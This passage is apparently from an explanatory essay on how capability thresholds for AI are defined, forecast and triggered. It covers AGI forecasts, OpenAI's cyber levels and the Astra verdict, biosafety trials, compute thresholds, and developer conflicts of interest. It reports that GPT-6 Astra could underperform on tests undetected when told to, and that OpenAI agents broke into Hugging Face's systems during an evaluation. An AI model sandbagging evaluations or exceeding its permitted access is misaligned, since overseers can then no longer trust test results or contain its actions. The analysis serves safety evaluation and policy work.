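- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and exploring all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

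A single "unified" system must do all four, so developers can't just connect four specialised programs. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for instance. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, even this carefully measured level depends on a majority vote by the author of the question and two AI experts he chooses.

When a user opened a related betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution. The table compares later medians with those for a harder Metaculus question about the first "general AI system". According to Longterm Wiki, that question requires the system to have general robotic abilities and to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine.

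| Copy of the Metaculus page | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy, with 1,523 forecasters | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

At the end of August 2025, the median date for weakly general AI was as early as 19 April 2027. From October 2025 to July 2026 it moved ten months later, while the median for the harder question moved eight months earlier. Both should have moved later if forecasters had concluded that AI was improving more slowly than they thought.

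Much of the delay would have occurred even if forecasters had learned only that the question was still open. In August 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of resolution before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it was on dates that had passed by 26 July 2026. Removing that part and finding the midpoint of the rest gives a new median of about July 2029. The actual median was nearly a year earlier. The even spread is a rough assumption, and some forecasters never update their answers, but the calculation shows that the median can move later without any pessimism about AI. The effect was smaller for the harder question, because forecasters had put little probability on dates before mid-2026.

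It remains unclear why the easier question hadn't resolved. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, a forum comment, argues that someone could fine-tune GPT-5 to meet the exam, common-sense and video-game criteria without making it more general. If that is right, the question may be unresolved because no developer wants to try. Companies have little commercial reason to train a leading model on a 1984 video game. A bettor on the market about 2025 gave the game and the "unified" rule as reasons to bet against. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes the Turing test as the hardest criterion because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

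The criteria are therefore a better explanation than a slowdown in capability, although the dates alone don't show whether a system would fail or nobody has tested it. If people later judge that a system qualified, the question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so weakly general AI might turn out to have arrived before some of the forecasts in the table were made.

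### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The group describes this event in words but uses a number to estimate its date. The forecasters decide how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, then follow the trend in time horizons to that length.

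Kokotajlo at first required a horizon of three years, meaning tasks that would take a skilled person three years, and later cut this to one year. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. The cut therefore brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months, or about 11 months if they double every seven.

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 7.4 doublings away and a three-year horizon is 9.0. At four months per doubling, AI would reach the first in about 30 months, in mid-2028, and the second in about 36 months, in early 2029. The project's model also allows for AI speeding up AI research, so the effect on its published dates may not match this calculation.

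The change in the requirement is a judgement about what programmers do. Test results alone could not show that one year is enough, because METR has no tasks close to that long. But the judgement matters less here than the uncertainty in the starting point. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress at the faster rate.

Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A reader who sees only the dates can't tell whether such a change reflects slower progress on the measured trend, a stricter idea of what AGI requires, or a different model connecting the two. Stating the required horizon separately at least lets critics accept the trend and dispute the requirement.

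### How the predictions in *AI 2027* turned out

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. It contains both predicted figures and descriptions of what AI systems would be like at each stage. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, grading the two kinds separately. It estimated that the quantitative measures had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

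The first grade can be used to adjust the scenario's dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, a development that *AI 2027* placed two years after publication would take about 37 months and arrive in May 2028 instead of April 2027. The adjustment is crude, since the 65% combines different measures and the pace may change, but it shows that the predicted pace was too fast, and by how much.

We learn less about the size of the error from "on pace". Suppose that in a scenario, companies find AI agents useful but unreliable in late 2025. That could come true whether agents improved exactly as predicted, at two-thirds of the predicted speed, or somewhat faster. A description that fits many possible outcomes is more likely to come true, so forecasters should get less credit when it does.

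The descriptions may still have earned a better grade because the forecasters understood how AI would change people's work better than they understood how quickly benchmark scores would rise. One could test this by asking people who hadn't seen the scenario to predict the same developments and checking whether they did as well. The forecasters' own organisation also did the grading, and it had more freedom in judging whether a description was on pace than in reading off a score.

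### What the record can support

Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates for AGI as a weak signal. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on an event that hasn't happened, and success with short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions of AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts resembled both non-experts' forecasts and past predictions that had failed. They are more confident in the overall shift towards earlier dates because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it.

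Quantitative levels can also be hard to forecast because public data are incomplete. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems. Costa had planned to forecast capability from training compute, but only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the model weights, 19 had no compute estimate. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon.

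This leaves a forecaster with almost no data for estimating how much additional compute lengthens the horizon. The seven systems also aren't a random sample, because they come from a limited period and companies choose whether to publish the information. A smooth line through the seven points could reflect better algorithms or a change in the tests instead of more compute.

Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time horizon tasks, to check whether the two sets of results were consistent. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If this held generally, a trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, even though the systems were the same. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.02 to 1.39, which gives a new doubling time of about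 5.0 to 6.9 months. Costa estimates that METR would need to measure about 31 systems on both versions to detect a 10% difference reliably.

Most of the evidence also comes from one source, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). That share partly reflects how Costa chose the systems, and he appears to count the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 systems separately. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to about 58%. Either way, an error in METR's tasks or method would affect many of the results, and agreement among them wouldn't reveal it.

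He doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. He wants anyone who publishes a dated forecast to state:

- the exact target
- the version of the test, and how it connects to earlier versions
- the model, tools and computing budget used in testing
- the systems on which both the predictor and the outcome are known
- how far the sources depend on one another
- a plan, fixed in advance, for checking the forecast against later results

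A forecast of a described level can meet the first requirement by naming a panel and its voting rule, as FRI does. Few forecasts of either kind meet all six requirements.

### What would settle the question

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Such a tournament could compare the two kinds of level if its organisers wrote the questions in pairs, one quantitative and one qualitative. The first question might be whether a model will complete half of a fixed set of three-week software projects by the end of 2027. The second would be whether most of a named panel of engineering managers will say by then that they would give a model such a project and check only the result. The same forecasters would answer both, and a second panel would independently judge the qualitative questions to show how often verdicts depend on who is asked.

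The organisers could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better: a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Because some questions are easier than others, the organisers would also need a simple comparison forecast for each kind of question. Suppose forecasters average 0.15 on the numerical questions, where extending the trend would have scored 0.20, and 0.18 on the descriptive questions, where a guess based on earlier verdicts would have scored 0.30. The numerical forecasts are more accurate, but they improve on the simple method by 25%, compared with 40% for the descriptive forecasts.

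Accurate forecasts of test scores would matter little if the scores didn't help predict the described events. The organisers could check this by giving half of a new group of forecasters the final test scores and asking everyone to predict the panel's verdicts. If the forecasters with the scores were much more accurate, forecasting scores would be a practical way to forecast the events. If both halves did equally well, skill at forecasting scores would be little help in predicting when an engineering manager would trust a model with the work.

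## Which kind of level triggers safeguards in time

A trigger can fire too late, after an AI system has had a dangerous capability for some time. By then, people may have misused the capability, or the system may have done damage on its own. A trigger can also be a false alarm, which means it fires for a system that doesn't have the capability.

If a level triggers safeguards too late, many people could die. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A false alarm delays a useful product and takes up engineers' time and computing power. It can also weaken security, because safeguards that stop criminals from finding software flaws can also stop people who want to fix them.

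These costs determine how sure a developer should be before it acts, so a trigger should require less evidence when the duty it imposes costs less. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent the harm, severe harm would cost $200 billion, and a model with the capability has a 5% chance of causing such harm if released unprotected. The expected loss from releasing such a model is then $10 billion, and the safeguards are worth their cost once the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 10%. A developer that waits until it is 90% sure will usually act too late.

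### High and Critical in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI defines its levels in words. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. The table gives the two levels for cybersecurity. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI commits to |
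|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and the attacks that exploit them. | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human intervention, it develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Alternatively, given only a high-level goal, it devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets. | "Halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

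OpenAI uses test scores to decide when to examine a model more closely. Before release, it runs automated tests on each model that might reach a new level, having chosen in advance the scores that suggest a level may be near. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as the results of attacks by outside experts. The group then judges all the evidence together, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If a model appears likely to reach a level, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before the formal decision.

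*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the High level as vague and possibly reached too late. The definition emphasizes automation, but AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. In December 2025, OpenAI described High differently, as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model could meaningfully assist an intruder long before it could replace one, so the December wording might trigger safeguards earlier than the framework's.

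### What "cannot rule out" changes

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each incident required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill: professional capture-the-flag contests, in which a model must break into a program to retrieve hidden text; a practice network called Cyber Range; and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

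All three tests are easier than a real attack on a serious target. The contests have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the practice network has no defenders. OpenAI therefore considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Earlier models had each failed at least one, which placed them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so the tests could not settle whether it had reached that level.

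If a framework requires safeguards only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, a developer can release the model without them while the question is still open. A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must add safeguards unless it produces evidence that the model is below the dangerous level.

Suppose 20 of 100 models have really reached High. If all 20 pass the three tests, along with 30% of the other 80, then 44 models pass, and each has a 45% chance of being High. A developer that requires proof would add no safeguards, although the chance is well above the 10% at which they became worthwhile in the earlier example. The cautious developer would protect all 44 models, including 24 false alarms.

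Small differences in scores can determine when such a trigger fires. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not operate consistently enough to be rated High. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of 102 attempts. If this test decided GPT-5.3-Codex's rating, repeating it could easily have changed that rating.

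The approach also fails if a dangerous model can do badly on the tests. Some models refuse to answer questions about weapons, which could make them look less capable than they are. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has reached a level. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra does this unprompted, but a low score from a model that can underperform undetected is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability.

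As models improve, they may all pass the tests, and then the tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached the level. OpenAI was already close to this point in December 2025, when it planned as though each new model could reach High. Planning this way protects against triggering safeguards too late at that level, but developers then have to use the next level up to decide which models need exceptional care.

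### From a first warning to a Critical verdict

Six months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could not rule out the next level, Critical cyber capability, in Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having reached the conclusion the night before, after a few days of preliminary test results and expert assessments.

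OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. The company had not yet classified Astra as Critical when it took these steps, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*.

It did so on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full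 control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The definition of Critical requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" critical systems. The attacks OpenAI described in most detail were on one browser and one operating system, so someone had to judge whether they indicated a more general ability. Requiring successful attacks on ten different systems would have made the verdict more certain but delayed it further.

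Because of the early warning, OpenAI had stronger protections in place 25 days before the formal verdict. If the company had waited for proof, people would have used Astra internally under weaker controls for most of August. Test scores and expert opinion prompted the warning, and the description specified which capability the warning was about.

OpenAI has also described some of the drawbacks of acting on the alarm. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, though this varies greatly between tasks. Many workloads involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, on 28 August. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate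 work, including network defense, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, a false alarm would have caused this extra computing, delay and disruption.

The capability level caused only part of the delay. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen its research systems.

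The break-in also shows that a trigger tied to release can come too late to protect testing. The framework required safeguards against misuse before a model at the High level was released, but the damage happened during an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. However, the company had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

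The Critical warning also came before OpenAI had finished updating the framework. In 2025 the company had expected to update it before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. Because OpenAI had not settled the full standard for Critical safeguards in advance, it had to tighten its security within days. It let work that met the new requirements continue, so whether it kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on whether those requirements count as the missing standard.

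By November, OpenAI had made safeguards depend less on a single trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Recognizing a model's capability late matters less when safeguards apply from the start of training.

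### Counting completed attacks

A more direct way to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack is to let it try one on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

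With a 30% success rate, this model would fall below a level set at "completes the attack in at least half of attempts". But someone who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A 50% threshold may therefore trigger safeguards too late for a capability that needs to work only once to do great damage. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires only that a model "can" carry out such attacks, although on hardened targets.

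Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 3 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Ten failures in a row don't rule a capability out, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of producing them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 5%, testers need 59 consecutive failures.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that failed ones have no consequences. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team, but AISI's simulated network had no active defenders. Completing the attack in the simulation is stronger evidence of danger than a quiz score, but it doesn't prove the model could break into a well-defended company.

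### Testing biological harm directly

For biological weapons, a test that comes close to the real harm takes much longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that most developers use a similar level. They ask whether a model helps people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or use biological weapons significantly more than other resources would. They haven't agreed on how much more help is "significant".

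The companies also use different baselines. In the Forum's list, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with whatever is publicly available. An up-to-date baseline can hide gradual progress. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 15% over the previous one, the chance roughly doubles (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), but no single model looks like a large step. With a fixed baseline, assessors would see the doubling, though the comparison becomes less realistic over time.

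Developers often start with written tests because they are quick. GPT-5.3-Codex and the models OpenAI compared it with all scored above the median expert on questions about problems in virology experiments, but below the median expert on a test about errors in published laboratory procedures. Only the first result suggests that the models can give expert-level help. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. The Forum concludes that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has reached the level.

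Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns helping people who have basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic acts as though its strongest models have reached it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

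The two statements are compatible, since a model can help experts a great deal without helping them make something new. But whether a model reaches the higher level depends heavily on how that level is worded. Anthropic's earlier policy, which the Forum quotes, defined it to include substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, for instance by speeding up existing processes. Mythos 5 might have come closer to meeting that definition.

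A randomized trial avoids some of these arguments by measuring what people achieve in a laboratory. Researchers gave 153 novices tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group.

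So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. A separate analysis of the tasks estimated how much AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

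Someone who requires proof of danger would conclude from this trial that safeguards are unnecessary, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling, so someone who requires proof of safety would still want them. By the time the results appeared, developers had released newer models. A trigger that depends on trials like this will usually be late, though the trials are useful for checking whether the faster tests measure the right thing.

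### Compute thresholds before and after training

Developers can work out whether a model will cross a compute threshold before they train it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows while planning this run that it will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but can test the model's hacking ability only once the model exists.

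The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite the compute, and the Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, delaying rules for "high-risk" systems, a category based on how people use AI, but not the rules for these general-purpose models.

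California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In California, developers above this threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These thresholds lead to testing, reporting and planning, not a mandatory halt to development, which would cost far more. Because a false alarm costs relatively little, regulators can accept a crude measure in return for an early warning.

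A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability halves each year. A capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about 3.3 years (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). A developer could then produce an equally dangerous model without exceeding even the EU's threshold, so the threshold would not trigger safeguards in time. Developers of larger but less dangerous models would still have to comply.

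InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which has proposed limits on perplexity, also wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds each agreed limit. Developers would then know in advance the perplexity level by which they must show this.

### How far below the threshold to set an alarm

With a quantitative level, a developer can calculate how early it needs a warning. Let *T* be the value at which the safeguards must be ready and *A* the lower value that triggers the warning. Suppose the metric doubles every *d* months, the developer tests its models every *t* months, and the safeguards take *s* months to prepare.

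In the worst case, the metric passes *A* just after a test. The developer finds out *t* months later and needs another *s* months to finish the safeguards. During that time the metric doubles (*t* + *s*)/*d* times and reaches *A* × 2^((*t* + *s*)/*d*). For the safeguards to be ready by the time the metric reaches *T*, the alarm has to be at

*A* = *T* / 2^((*t* + *s*)/*d*)

The table shows *A* as a percentage of *T*. The doubling times are three of the estimates for METR's time horizons: about seven months for the period since 2019, about four months in later readings, and 89 days for the period since 2024 in METR's January 2026 table.

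| Testing interval and preparation time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards ready at once | 74% | 59% | 49% |
| Tests every month, safeguards take 3 months | 67% | 50% | 39% |
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 3 months | 55% | 35% | 24% |
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 6 months | 41% | 21% | 12% |

Suppose a level is defined as a time horizon of 40 hours, tests run every three months, and safeguards take three months to put in place. The alarm then needs to be set at about 22 hours if horizons double every seven months, 14 hours if they double every four, and just under 10 hours if they double every 89 days. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not reliably tell when a model had reached the 22-hour alarm.

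If growth turns out to be slow, an early alarm leads the developer to prepare safeguards long before they are needed. For example, if the developer sets the alarm for a doubling time of 89 days but the true figure is seven months, the metric takes about 14 months to get from the alarm to the threshold, and the safeguards are ready 8 to 11 months early. Testing more often or preparing safeguards in advance lets the developer set the alarm higher without acting late.

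The formula assumes steady growth, but capability often jumps from one model to the next. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialized in programming, scored 76% in November. If OpenAI had set the level at 70% and assumed a doubling time of seven months, the alarm would have been at 39%. GPT-5 was below the alarm, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already past the level itself.

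The formula also works poorly for percentages, because a score of 76% can't double. It works better for quantities without a fixed ceiling, such as time horizons or compute. If measurement error means a model's true value could be twice the measured one, the developer should widen the margin by halving *A* again.

Assessors can leave a margin before a level described in words, even though it has no number to divide. OpenAI does this by committing to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to reach a level. Assessors can't tell from that phrase how many months' warning they will get, so the company would still need to estimate how fast the underlying abilities are improving and how long the safeguards will take.

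### Which thresholds experts favour

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society what they wanted from thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

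The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average rating of 1.56. They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable (1.46). They were much less sure that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative (a range of values), and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement.

They generally favoured different thresholds for different purposes. One threshold might identify models that need closer study, and another might determine whether a developer can release a model. Most agreed that compute alone shouldn't decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They disagreed most about whether any threshold should use compute, and almost as much about whether a capability threshold should determine if development pauses.

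Private-sector respondents were less keen on compute thresholds as a reason for closer scrutiny, giving them an average rating of −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. They made up only about a fifth of those who gave their sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Schuett and colleagues also report a public consultation with 45 participants. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect measure of risk, and 19 mentioned its main advantage, which is that regulators can use it before a developer builds or releases a system. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds alongside other kinds, while three thought compute alone was enough. One participant warned that regulators would have too many models to examine if they set the threshold too low and would miss harmful models if they set it too high.

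The survey measured which thresholds experts preferred, not which had worked. The experts answered more than a year before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and the questions may have encouraged them to think of thresholds as desirable.

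## How each kind holds up when the assessor has a stake in the result

The company deciding whether its model has reached a capability level usually gains or loses from the answer, which is one reason to want thresholds that outsiders can verify. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release by months, and a high score on a famous benchmark can win customers.

Critics of both kinds of level can point to real cases. Critics of levels described in words say that a company can reinterpret the description once reaching the level has consequences the company wants to avoid. Critics of numerical levels say that a company can raise or lower a score without changing the ability it is meant to measure, for instance by training on similar tasks or by testing the model with poor tools.

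### A definition of AGI with money attached

For years, part of OpenAI's business relationship with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft invested in 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to what OpenAI had developed. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim.

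Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the definition of AGI through successive agreements. OpenAI's 2018 charter set the standard as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and lawyers could dispute the meaning of "most" at length. According to a report by The Information, which Willison quotes from a summary by TechCrunch, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

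The profit test uses a number, but profit is a poor measure of ability. A fairly ordinary chatbot with a billion users could eventually earn $100 billion from advertising, while a system that could do most jobs might earn little if rivals sold similar ones cheaply. The reported wording concerned what the systems were able to earn, so the companies might also have needed to forecast sales.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Less depended on the verdict than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it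 stood to gain from OpenAI's success whatever the panel decided. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the panel or how the panel would define AGI.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed from their agreement the question of whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison interprets these changes as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. The new terms depend on dates and a sum of money, which either company can check without judging what an AI system can do.

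The companies changed the test and its consequences, so OpenAI never had to rewrite its charter. The charter's description was too vague for a contract between parties with opposing interests, which supports the critics of qualitative levels. But the number that replaced it was less closely related to the ability the charter described, and the public learned of it only through the press.

### What Anthropic changed in its policy

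In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company changed some of its levels and, separately, what it promises to do when a model reaches them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the old and new versions.

The old policy had two levels for AI that does AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress. The new policy has a single level, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic had already interpreted AI R&D-5 this way, so in effect it dropped the lower level. It also divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones, added a level for AI systems in a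 position to commit high-stakes sabotage, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for removing them.

The change in consequences was larger. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It now promises to maintain its existing protections whatever other companies do. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by most state attackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models but can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. The old promise was weaker than many readers thought, because a clause let Anthropic relax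 its safeguards if rivals went ahead without equivalent ones.

On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling out that level required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Given the timing, a suspicious reader could conclude that the company dropped a level its next model was about to reach. In its defence, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting to be certain about the level.

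Anthropic (2026) wrote that its pre-set levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It also argued that one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone, and would fall behind less careful rivals if it stopped to try.

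Williams and Freund report that another of Anthropic's reasons is that the company has an incentive not to find that a model has reached a level if that finding leads to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous with less serious consequences for itself. This makes an honest verdict more likely, but the verdict also does less to protect anyone.

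Anthropic had to clarify the new AI research level five weeks later, even though the level contains a number. Readers could have taken a doubled pace to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power, so that doubling the researchers' output alone multiplies the pace by √2, or about 1.41. A model that made researchers twice as productive would then reach the level on the productivity reading but fall well short on the capabilities reading. Anthropic chose the capabilities reading.

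Outsiders can examine all these changes because Anthropic keeps its old policies online and has published marked-up copies of each version since 3.0. It is much harder for them to tell how close Opus 4.6 came to AI R&D-4, or whether a company with nothing at stake would have reached the same conclusion.

### Two scores on the same day

Numerical scores involve judgements too. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

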